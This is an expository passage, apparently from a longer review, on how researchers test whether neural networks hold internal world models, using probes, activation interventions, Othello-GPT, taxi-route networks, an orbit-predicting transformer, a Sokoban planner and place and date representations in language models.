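Low selectivity can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74% on random labels and so looked unselective, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random labels is always due to the probe. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks, high selectivity indicates that the network encodes the property. But a network can encode a property without using it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compares networks trained on tasks that required a grammatical property, such as tense, with networks whose tasks didn't require it. Probes read the property about equally well from both.

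### Changing the activations

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers intervene on its activations. One method is to erase the information. If a probe reads a property along a single direction u in activation space, where u has length 1, a researcher can remove that direction from an activation pattern a:

a′ = a − (a · u) u

For example, removing the direction (1, 0, 0) from the pattern (3, 1, 2) leaves (0, 1, 2). The rest of the network then runs on the altered pattern. If the network performs worse, it may have been relying on the removed direction. Removing random directions provides a comparison, because any damage might hurt performance.

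In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used erasure to study BERT, a language network that fills in missing words. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how important that property was for BERT's predictions, so probing alone is a poor guide to what a network uses.

A failed intervention is also hard to interpret. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) studied networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another. It tried to erase the correct answer from their activations, but their performance barely changed. The networks almost certainly used that information to produce their answers, so the method probably left other copies of it.

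A successful intervention can mislead because one activation pattern may carry several kinds of information. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, imagines BERT choosing between "waves" and "wave" after "The man with the children". In this example, erasing the information about which nouns are singular makes BERT unsure which verb to use, which suggests that it was using that information. But if the erasure also scrambled BERT's information about which words depend on which, the scrambling might explain the result instead.

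### Criteria for representing and for modelling

Machine-learning researchers often call any internal state of a network a representation, so they claim very little by using the word. On Harding's stricter account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria, each with its own test.

- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property. The test is whether a probe can read it from inputs that it wasn't trained on.
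- *Use*: the network uses this information to perform its task. The test is whether erasing it makes the output worse in an expected way.
- *Misrepresentation*: the activations can be wrong about the property. The test is whether correcting an error in them improves the output in an expected way.

Erasing information from a network shows that the network was using it only if the output changes in an expected way. Suppose a network gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If we erase the information about whether the subject is singular or plural, the two should become about equally likely. If the network switches to "was" instead, its output has got worse, but this doesn't show that it was using that information.

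Harding illustrates error with the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". Suppose BERT wrongly classifies it as ungrammatical, and a possible explanation is that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, we would change the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, while their outputs for other properties stay roughly the same. If the explanation is right, BERT's confidence that the sentence is grammatical should increase.

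These tests depend on the probes using activations much as the rest of the network does, and nobody knows in advance how the network uses them. Harding therefore wants an intervention to work according to *every* plausible probe, but accepts that real experiments can only approximate this.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, largely agrees with Harding about information and use but drops the criterion about error. Overall accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Someone who drives only on highways can manage with a map that is wrong about everything else, and someone who always holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. This is a fair warning about Harding's *test*, but the criterion requires only that error be possible, and Harding allows that errors don't always make performance worse. Yetman also objects that Harding ties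 representation to a single task, whereas a map of Toronto should help explain journeys between any two points in the city.

A receptor can meet all three of Harding's criteria. The frog's cell carries information about flies, the frog would catch fewer flies without it, and the cell can fire at a pellet by mistake. Harding wants her criteria to suit many theories of representation, so receptors meeting them is not a flaw. But passing her tests wouldn't show that a network contains a model in Ramsey's sense.

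Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, set out to define models specifically. Their illustration is a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner by camera. The world w is the actual living room, and a process α, here the camera, turns it into data x. The first part of the network turns the data into activations z, and the rest turns those into an output y, which drives the motors:

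x = α(w),  z = f₁(x),  y = f₂(z)

The activations contain a world model if some simple function g reads from them a simplified description of the world, φ(w):

g(z) = φ(w)

For the vacuum cleaner, φ(w) might be the robot's position on a floor plan. In practice the match need only be approximate. The function g is in effect a probe and must be simple, and φ must be simple or at least understandable. Otherwise, we could choose an elaborate g and call whatever it produced a model.

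The definition still lets in some trivial cases, so Li and colleagues add further conditions:

- A world model is *learned* only if no comparably simple function can read it directly from the data. Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of some facts about the world, so finding such a map inside a network may reveal little about the network.
- It is *emergent* only if no comparably simple function can read it from the output. If we train a network to report whether a review is favourable, it would be unsurprising to find that information inside.
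- It is *causal* if its state determines some aspect of the output, though not necessarily all of it. Researchers can test this by setting the activations themselves.

The first two conditions have no counterpart in Harding's criteria, and they rule out results that could look impressive if judged by a probe alone. But one of Li and colleagues' examples is a single neuron in a network that predicts the next character of product reviews. The neuron's activation followed the reviewer's feelings, and researchers could make the network write positive or negative text by fixing the activation at different values. Ramsey might well call this neuron a receptor. Li and colleagues say they want a minimal definition, and they don't require a model to predict the effects of actions or the network to use any relation between its states.

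### Whether the relations matter

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) draws on Shea's account of exploited correspondence to ask two questions about any match between a network's states and the world. The first is whether later processing responds to the relations between the states (*causal sensitivity*). The second is whether the network's success depends on how well those relations match the target (*success relevance*).

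In Shea's example, a person's neurons differ slightly in hue. We might be able to pair the neurons with objects around the person so that the order of the hues matches some order among the objects. But nothing in the brain responds to differences in hue, so the hues don't represent that order.

A network may not use the distances between its activation patterns. NETtalk, for example, never computes anything from the distance between two patterns. Williams notes that changing individual activations and tracing the effects can't settle whether a network uses these distances, because it shows that the states matter without showing that the relations between them do.

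The success relevance question rules out accidental matches, like the earlier one between an animal's delays and four siblings' ages. To answer it, we have to know what counts as success, so studying the network's internal workings isn't enough.

### Two networks on a ring

These tests can give different results, as an invented example shows. A token sits on a ring of twelve places, numbered 0 to 11 clockwise. A network receives the starting place and then a series of moves, each between one and eleven places clockwise. It must output the token's final place.

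Network A has twelve hidden units, one for each place. The code for each place sets that place's unit to 1 and the others to 0, so all the codes are equally far apart. To make a move, the network finds the code nearest to its current state and looks up the code stored for that place and that move. This takes 12 × 11 = 132 stored entries.

Network B has two hidden units. Its code for place p is a point on a circle:

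code(p) = (cos 30p°, sin 30p°)

The network rotates the point by 30k degrees to move k places. Moving three places therefore takes the code for place 0, (1, 0), to the code for place 3, (0, 1).

A linear probe reads the token's place perfectly from either network. For network A, the score for each place is simply the activation of its unit. For network B, if the activations are x and y, the score for place q is:

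score(q) = x cos 30q° + y sin 30q°

This value is 1 for the correct place and at most about 0.87 for any other. So both networks carry complete information about the token's place, which a simple rule can extract.

Swapping in a different code doesn't distinguish the two networks either. If the token is at place 2 and we replace each network's state with its code for place 8, both will answer 9 after a move of one. Both networks meet Harding's criteria, since they use the information and can be wrong about where the token is.

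They also meet most of Li and colleagues' conditions. The model counts as learned because the token's place isn't a linear function of the moves, since the count starts again after 11. On a straight road it wouldn't count as learned, because the token's place would be the starting place plus the moves. The model isn't emergent, because the output is the place itself. It could be emergent if the network instead had to output the place's colour and several places shared each colour, but that change wouldn't distinguish A from B.

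To tell the networks apart, we can measure the rotation that takes the code for place 0 to the code for place 3, then apply the same rotation when the token is at place 5. Network B then outputs 8. In network A, the rotation affects only units 0 and 3, so the code for place 5 doesn't change and the network still outputs 5. This shows that only B's codes are arranged like the ring.

The rotation test doesn't show that B's *updating* relies on the circular arrangement of its codes. A network C could have the same circular codes as B but make its moves by looking up stored entries, as A does. C would pass the test too, because the rotation takes it from one stored code to another. Like the hue of Shea's neurons, C's circle exists but nothing responds to it.

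Another intervention distinguishes B from A and C. Before each of three moves, we nudge the state 10 degrees clockwise round the circle, in the direction of increasing place numbers. B rotates whatever state it is given, so the nudges add up to 30 degrees and B outputs the place after the correct one. In C, the nudged state is still nearest to its original code, so the lookup replaces it with an exact stored code and the answer is correct. Nudges of this size, in any direction, don't change A's answer either.

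| Test | A: separate codes, lookup | C: circular codes, lookup | B: circular codes, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe reads the place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Swapping codes changes the answer to match | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A rotation measured at one place works at others | No | Yes | Yes |
| Small nudges add up | No | No | Yes |

We can use the nudges to answer Williams's question about causal sensitivity for B. To test success relevance, we could move B's code for place 1 from 30 degrees to 50, and adjust the parts that write and read codes so that 50 degrees stands for place 1. A move of one place would then take the state from 50 degrees to 80, which is nearer to place 3 at 90 than to place 2 at 60. B would give the wrong answer because its angles would no longer match the ring. C would still give the right answer if its stored entries used the new code.

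The nudge test can miss a model, however. If B reset its state to the nearest code after each move, it would erase the nudges while still relying on rotation. Even network A might count as a model of another type, because its states follow one another in the same order as the token's places, which is roughly what Facchin calls a structural simulation. But A lacks a model in the geometry of its activation space, which is the kind researchers claim to have found when they discover that a network's codes form a circle.

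| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe succeeds | Information about the target is present and readable | Whether the probe learned the task, and whether the network uses the information |
| The probe also beats a suitable control | The result isn't due to the shortcut that the control tests | Whether the network uses the information |
| Erasing or replacing a state changes the output as expected | The network uses what the state carries | Whether relations between states matter |
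| Altering a relation between states has a consistent effect on later processing | Processing is sensitive to that relation | Whether its match with the target explains success |
| Performance gets worse as the match gets worse | The network exploits the match | Whether exploiting a match is enough for representation |

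## Networks trained on games, routes and planning tasks

Researchers know the exact state of a board game after every move, so they can compare it with a network's activations. They can do the same with a street map or a simulated solar system. Since 2022, they have used these small environments to test whether trained networks contain models of them, and later studies have changed how we should interpret several of the early results.

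### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Because a disc can change colour several times, a list of the moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on such lists and called it Othello-GPT. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. Each move was written as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, one for every square except the four in the centre, which hold discs at the start. The network had to predict a legal next move, and the training data contained no description of the board or the rules. They trained one version on 20 million games of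 random legal moves, and another on most of a collection of about 140,000 games between human players.

In new games, the top prediction of the version trained on random games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memory alone can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues trained another network on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

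They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, while probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time. The same hidden-layer probes were wrong 26.2% of the time on a network with random weights, so they hadn't just learned the game themselves.

To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed its activations until a probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They then ran the remaining layers and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions judged against the same altered board. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game can produce, with 0.06 errors instead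 of 2.59. The network can't have seen those boards in training, so it must have been combining information about separate squares.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represented the board linearly. Their probes classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, with up to 99.6% accuracy. Earlier linear probes for black and white had done badly because a direction that means black on one turn means white on the next, so a single weighted sum can't identify a disc's colour on every turn. Nanda and colleagues could also change a disc's colour by adding a single vector to the activations in each layer, which left 0.10 errors on average.

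One might still suspect that the probes do well because most of the board is easy to predict. Discs never move, and many keep their original colour. *How High Is 0.6?*, a re-examination of several probing results, therefore uses a baseline board on which no disc ever changes colour, and measures how much of the remaining gap a probe closes:

share of gap closed = (probe accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy)

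*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right 99% of the time and closed 92% of the gap. The activations therefore carry the results of captures, the difficult part of working out the board.

### One board or many local rules

Othello-GPT seems to track the board using very specific rules, whereas a conventional program would normally apply one general capture rule to every square and direction. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes one such rule, followed by a unit that Lin and colleagues discovered the year before. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the unit changes the board code to show B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the opponent of whoever moves next. The rule applies whether or not there was a disc on D4, so it must sometimes be wrong, and other units presumably correct it.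 Lin and colleagues also found units in later layers that respond to the particular patterns that make a move legal, and confirmed the units' role by intervening on them.

Critics describe such a network as a "bag of heuristics" rather than a coherent model. A network with many local rules could also have a general procedure, and Nanda and colleagues found signs that this one has more than one way of choosing moves. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes had the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes could first read the whole board correctly, and this became more common towards the end. As the board fills up, each empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler cues may be enough. But changing the board code late in the game still changed the predictions, leaving 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the change, so the network seems to use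 the board code even when it also has a shortcut.

The board code can be a representation even though the network computes it with local rules, because an inelegant method can still produce an accurate map. It is harder to tell whether the code is a set of receptors or a structural representation.

On its own, the code for a single square looks a lot like a receptor, since it responds reliably to the disc on that square. But the codes for all the squares are present at once, and later units combine them, because whether a move is legal depends on several squares in a line. In this respect, the board code is more like a road map than a fuel gauge. It is much less clear that the network exploits relations between the codes. A unit that combines the codes for A4, B4, C4 and D4 needs connections to them, but it doesn't need the code for A4 to be closer to the code for B4 than to the code for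 H8. If we rearranged the codes in activation space and adjusted the connections to match, the network could play just as well.

In 2022, Li and colleagues plotted the weights of their probes in three dimensions, joined the points for neighbouring squares, and saw something like the grid of the board. But even the network with random weights produced a jumbled version of the grid, and the plot doesn't show that the trained network uses the grid.

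*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), a more recent study, looks for a different kind of structure. It points out that squares and colours are distinct concepts, a distinction that separate probes don't capture. The network may build its code for "D4 is mine" by combining a part for D4 with a part for "mine". If so, we could measure the change that turns "mine" into "yours" on one square, work out the corresponding change for another, and check whether the network's predictions change accordingly. This would resemble the rotation test for networks on a ring. Success would show that the network has a systematic code for who owns a disc, but not that it uses an arrangement of codes that matches the layout of the board.

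In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) looked for evidence that didn't depend on probes. They trained seven types of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and searched for a linear mapping that aligned one network's activations with another's. The activations were very similar after this mapping, which they take as considerably stronger evidence that the networks had learned the layout of the board. But the mapping compares the networks only with each other, and two networks could match because both contain the same collection of receptors. The result shows that different networks find similar solutions, but not that the solution is a model of the board.

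The study also found that, after training on all the random games, every model had an error rate below 0.1% when it had to produce one legal move, but between 2.8% and 6.2% when it had to produce two in a row.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Predicting legal moves can be a very weak test of whether a network has a model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a version of Connect-4 that has seven columns and continues until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board will make legal moves more than 99% of the time.

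Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer sequences. They took start and end points from real taxi rides in Manhattan and used a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave the start, the destination and then a list of turns, such as "north, north-west, east". One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, another from 31 million routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths, and a third from 91 million random walks.

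The first of Vafa and colleagues' two new measures compares different routes to the same intersection. If the destination is also the same, the same continuations should be possible however the taxi got there. The second measure takes two different situations and checks whether the network correctly identifies which continuations are possible in one but not the other. They also tested the networks with detours, replacing some of a network's chosen turns with random legal ones and checking whether it still reached the destination by a valid route. In this table, a perfect score is 1.

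| Test | Shortest routes | Altered shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe reads the location | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Treats the same situation alike | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Tells different situations apart | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, detours at 10% of turns | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, detours at 75% of turns | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

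When there were no detours, the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest possible route 97% of the time. But it had learned little that helped once the taxi left that route.

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by each network's routes. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map looked little like Manhattan, with streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. They then added random errors to correct routes, at the same rate as this network's errors, and reconstructed a map from those. That map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone didn't explain the flaws in the network's map.

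On the same tests, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well, and it kept producing nearly perfect games when the researchers forced it to make unexpected moves. The version trained on human games failed both tests. Random games and random walks cover many more situations than expert play or efficient routes, which may be why networks trained on random data learn more of the underlying structure.

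### A good map and a poor sense of location

The implied street map is reconstructed from a network's behaviour, and errors in that behaviour can have causes other than a faulty map. A driver with a perfect map will still take wrong turns after losing track of where the car is. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) argue in *World Modeling in Transformers* that this happened to the network trained on random walks.

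Averaging the network's activations whenever the taxi was at a given intersection and subtracting the overall average gave a direction in activation space for that intersection. These directions were enough to identify the taxi's location at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections.

Beckmann and colleagues tested whether the network used the directions. They chose two intersections that were each one move from the destination but required different moves to reach it. When the taxi was at one intersection, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the activations and added the other's. The network then chose the right move for the other intersection in 93% of 200 cases. It never did so when the activations were left unchanged, and did so only 8% of the time when they added the direction for a random intersection instead.

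Beckmann and colleagues also tested whether the network had learned how the intersections are connected. They added the direction for one intersection, gave the network a move, and measured which other intersection's direction increased most. This was the correct intersection for 76.6% of the streets, and the correct one was in the top five for 93.3%. The network also has a compass-like circular code for the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the taxi's moves were still legal, but it rarely reached distant destinations.

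According to Beckmann and colleagues, the failures come from the way the network stores the intersections. It has 1,600 activations per layer but more than 4,500 intersections to tell apart, so their directions have to overlap, which researchers call *superposition*. If the signal for the taxi's true location weakens, the direction for another intersection can become the most active, and the network may choose a move that is legal there but not where the taxi is. This was more likely in the tests than in training. Test routes typically connected places 32 moves apart, whereas training routes started 9 moves from their destination.

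*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already changed the test routes for a similar reason, to avoid mistaking poor long-range planning for an incoherent map.

Beckmann and colleagues tested their explanation by strengthening the direction for the correct intersection after every move. The share of routes with no illegal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, the success rate with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the score on the measure comparing different routes to the same place rose from 0.52 to 0.69. These improvements support the explanation, although more than a quarter of the routes with detours still failed.

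Beckmann and colleagues cite teleportation as evidence that the network satisfies the philosophers' requirement of exploitation, but teleportation only swaps one code for another. Every network in the ring example passed a similar test, including one whose codes were all equally far apart. The experiment on streets is better evidence because it suggests that the code for an intersection and the code for a move together produce the code for the next intersection. Beckmann and colleagues also found that the network updates its location from its earlier estimates rather than recalculating it from the whole list of moves. The transitions between codes therefore matter to the network's success, and they match the transitions between intersections. This is similar to the co-activation of place cells in the rat.

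The network may store each of these links separately, as the lookup networks on the ring stored their moves. This seems a weaker objection here, because no simple formula gives the streets of Manhattan, and a street map is largely a record of which places connect. The role of the distances between codes is less clear. A linear readout can predict an intersection's latitude and longitude very accurately from its direction, but Beckmann and colleagues say they haven't shown that the network uses this information.

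Their defence also applies mainly to networks trained on random walks. The same method reached 90% accuracy for only 12.7% of intersections in the networks trained on shortest routes, and 17.1% in those trained on altered shortest routes. The probes in the table did better partly because their scores are averages over examples, so getting the busiest intersections right counts for more. These networks still had a usable compass, which may be all they needed for routes that always head towards the destination.

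### Orbits and Newton's law

Johannes Kepler could predict a planet's position from the shape of its orbit, but only Isaac Newton's theory of forces explained that shape and applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's theory.

They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict the planets' positions. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then *fine-tuned* the network, which means training it further on a new task. The new task was to output the force on a planet, which Newton's law of gravitation gives as

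F = G × m_planet × m_sun / r²

where G is a constant and r is the distance between the planet and its sun. If the network had learned Newton's theory, it should have needed few examples. Instead its predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and it found a different and nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't even mention the distance. The same program recovered the correct law from a comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and positions.

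This comparison isn't entirely fair to the network. Dividing the force by the planet's mass gives its acceleration:

acceleration = G × m_sun / r²

The planet's own mass cancels out, so a light planet and one ten times as heavy follow almost the same path. The network received only positions, which contain very little information about the planet's mass, even though the force depends on it. The comparison model received the mass directly. This can't explain all of the failure, because the distance and the sun's mass do affect the path, and a network that had learned Newton's theory should have got their contribution to the force roughly right.

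The result is good evidence that the network didn't organise its predictions around forces. It is weaker evidence that the network had no model at all, because Kepler's geometry is also a model of orbits. We would have to look at the network's activations to find out whether it contained a model like Kepler's.

Vafa and colleagues applied a more general version of their test to Othello. They labelled every board 0 or 1 at random, fine-tuned a network on a few labelled games, and looked at how it labelled others. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to two games that lead to the same board, and its labels for different boards should be unrelated. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for giving the same board the same label, about the same as an untrained one. It scored 0.62 for telling different boards apart, below the untrained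 network's 0.84. The trained networks tended to group boards that have the same legal moves.

This need not conflict with the accurate board code in Othello-GPT, because a network can contain a code without using it when it learns something new. The test may also be unfair to a network that represents boards square by square. Such a network would treat similar boards as similar, but the random labels make that structure useless, since boards that differ by one disc have unrelated labels.

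A network can group situations by their legal moves and still have a detailed map. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in their taxi network, where the directions for 91% of intersections were closest to the average direction for intersections with the same legal moves. The grouping helped the network, because when it confused two intersections with similar directions, its next move was usually still legal.

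### Plans in a Sokoban player

The networks discussed so far track a present state. Planning also requires representing future moves, which can't cause the states that represent them because they haven't happened yet. A network that forms plans internally is therefore a good candidate for using representations off-line.

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid with walls and onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner may make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a Sokoban-playing agent called DRC. DRC learned from rewards, as agents do in reinforcement learning. It is *model-free*, meaning that its designers gave it no component for predicting the effects of its actions, so if it can plan, it must have learned how.

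Bush and colleagues trained probes to read concepts that would be useful in a plan. For example, a probe could be trained to predict from DRC's present activations which way it will later push a box from a particular square. Accurate predictions wouldn't be enough to show planning, since a skilled player's future moves are often predictable from the position on the board. Bush and colleagues therefore also tracked how the apparent plans developed inside the network, and changed the activations to check that the plans affected the agent's actions.

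They found that DRC's plans influenced its behaviour. The internal process looked like a search that extends several possible paths at the same time, both forwards from the boxes and backwards from their target squares. During training, these plans emerged at about the same time as the agent began to do better when given extra computing time before acting, which is another sign of planning.

A search can use extra time to extend or correct a path, whereas an agent that only reacts to the board with stored habits has no obvious use for it. A search also has to account for which squares are adjacent and where the walls are, or the path won't work when the agent tries it. If Bush and colleagues' description is right, DRC exploits a match between steps in its internal process and possible moves in the puzzle. This is close to Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's account of off-line use, in which a process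 inside the system transforms a vehicle and the results guide action.

DRC's designers, however, supplied the spatial arrangement by using a convolutional network, whose layers preserve the grid layout of the input. Training added the ability to search over that arrangement. The board is also always in DRC's input, and only the future course of the game is missing, so its planning is more like studying a map during a journey than remembering a city from home.

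### A theorem about general agents

Studying agents one at a time can't show that all capable agents have models, so theorists have long hoped for a general proof. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that they took to show that the simplest good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Li and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on defining world models, say the theorem depends on assumptions that are unlikely to hold for real neural networks.

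In a newer proof, Richens and colleagues show that one can work out from certain agents' choices approximately how likely each action is to lead to each state (*General agents contain world models*, 2025). The agent must pursue many different goals, including goals with many steps, and its chance of success must always be within a fixed margin of the best possible. The proof also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe it fully, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The next state must depend only on the current state and the agent's action. The theorem does not cover agents that are good only at immediate goals.

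For example, suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time. Over the next ten pulls, an agent can aim for the door to open either at most k times or more than k times, and its first action shows which goal it has chosen.

| k | Chance of "at most k" | Chance of "more than k" | Better goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most 7 |
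| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most 8 |

A good agent changes its choice between 6 and 7, so we can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten. With longer goals, we could estimate the probability more precisely. We can therefore learn something about what the agent's actions do from its choices, without looking inside it.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that, like most real ones, can't observe everything.

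Richens and colleagues conclude that the activations of any sufficiently capable and general agent must encode a world model, since its choices depend on its activations. This is true if "encode" means only that someone could recover the model, though the procedure may be complicated and may need the agent's answers to a great many questions. In their definition, Li and colleagues require a *simple* function that reads the model from the activations, and the theorem doesn't guarantee one. They also point out that a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up every possible sequence of moves in a table, and that calling this a model of the game would be unhelpful. Similarly, an agent with a huge table of goals and actions could satisfy the theorem. Its knowledge of the door would be tacit in Ramsey's sense, a fact about how it would choose in various circumstances.

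In practice, such a table would be impossibly large. If there are ten places and a goal is a list of ten places to visit in order, there are 10 billion goals. An agent with limited memory has to reuse what it learns about one goal when it pursues another, and knowledge of what each action does is an obvious thing to reuse. Real general agents therefore plausibly use internal models. But this argument from efficiency is not part of the theorem, and it doesn't establish what form the models take.

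The taxi network shows that the model we recover from an agent's behaviour can differ from the one inside it. The network wasn't competent enough for the theorem to apply, but its routes implied a map with impossible streets, while its activations contained a fairly accurate map. An agent's choices depend on its map and on everything else that affects how it uses the map. To learn whether a competent agent uses a model, we would still have to find a candidate in its activations, alter the relations within it, and see whether the agent's choices change accordingly.

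## Language models and the objection that they only meet text

Othello-GPT learned from the moves of a game, and the taxi network from turns through a street map. A large language model learns from books, web pages and conversations, most of which are about things outside the text. It splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of activations. Each layer updates this list, drawing partly on earlier tokens. The model uses the final list for the latest token to compute how likely each possible token is to come next. A text-only model receives nothing but tokens, so it is hard to see how its activations could represent the city of Warsaw and not just the word "Warsaw".

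### The octopus on the cable

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this worry with a thought experiment. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at spotting patterns and remembers which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders in the other's place. Its small talk is convincing, but it has never seen a coconut and can't connect the signal for "coconut" with one. Then the islander invents a catapult. According to Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the octopus is supposed to be at a loss here, because the earlier messages contain nothing about how a catapult works.

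Williams points out that Bender and Koller were asking whether such a system understands language, which is a slightly different question from whether it has internal states that represent the world. But the story raises a similar problem for both questions. The story is most persuasive if an internal state can represent something only through causal contact with it. Receptors seem to work this way, since the frog's cell responds to flies in front of it. With structural representations, however, a model might be able to represent cities without any causal contact with them, if the relations among its activations match the relations among the cities.

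### Colours, places and dates

Researchers have found many such matches. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) studied colour words in three similar networks, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They used an existing survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour samples. Each sample has a position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which colours that look more different to people are farther apart. For each of the 18 most common colour words, they averaged the positions of the samples that people had given that name. They then recorded each network's activations for the same words, for example in short sentences about red or blue objects.

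One of their tests compares the two spaces without training a probe. It asks whether the spaces agree about which of two pairs of colours is more alike, for example whether violet and purple are closer than violet and olive. The score, Kendall's τ, is roughly

τ = (agreements − disagreements) / comparisons

If the spaces agree on 62% of the comparisons and disagree on 38%, τ is 0.24. The other test trains a linear map from activations to colour positions and subtracts its score on shuffled colours from its score on the real colours.

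Abdou and colleagues ran the same tests on two simpler methods. fastText gives each word a single fixed list of numbers, based on the words that appear around it. The simplest method only counts how often words occur near each other, and compares this with chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

| Source of the colour codes | Agreement with colour space (τ) | Linear map, minus control |
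|---|---|---|
| BERT, best layer | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA, best layer | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| fastText | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Word counts, up to three words apart | 0.17 | 0.71 |

All four values of τ are modest but unlikely to be due to chance. Abdou and colleagues conclude that language models match colour space better than the simpler methods do, but the difference in these figures is small. Much of the structure of human colour vision is apparently present in the patterns of words people use together. The match was worse for colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", where the word conveys little about how anything looks.

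Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, represents locations and dates. They collected the names of about 40,000 places around the world, 30,000 in the United States and 20,000 in New York City. They also collected the names of historical figures with their years of death, songs, films and books with their release dates, and news headlines with their publication dates. They ran each name or headline through an already trained model, then trained linear probes to predict the coordinates or date from the model's activations.

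They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

On names that the probes hadn't seen in training, R² for the largest model was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for the United States and 0.36 for New York. It was 0.84 for deaths, 0.89 for release dates and 0.75 for headlines. Probes with a hidden layer did hardly any better. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) had tested smaller models on 3,527 cities and, as Gurnee and Tegmark report, found only limited geographic information.

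A probe could produce a map that the model doesn't contain. Suppose the model has a separate direction in activation space for each country, such as "in France" or "in Japan", but nothing that relates the countries to one another. A probe could learn to output the centre of a country whenever that country's direction is active. Its predictions would be fairly accurate, but only because it had learned the countries' locations from its own training data. Gurnee and Tegmark raise this worry. To test it, they trained probes with all the places in one country left out, then used them to predict the locations of those places.

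Gurnee and Tegmark measured the error for each place as the fraction of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the place's country was missing from the probe's training data. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not at the right distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has a geometry of places, since a hierarchy of regions larger and smaller than countries might produce the same result.

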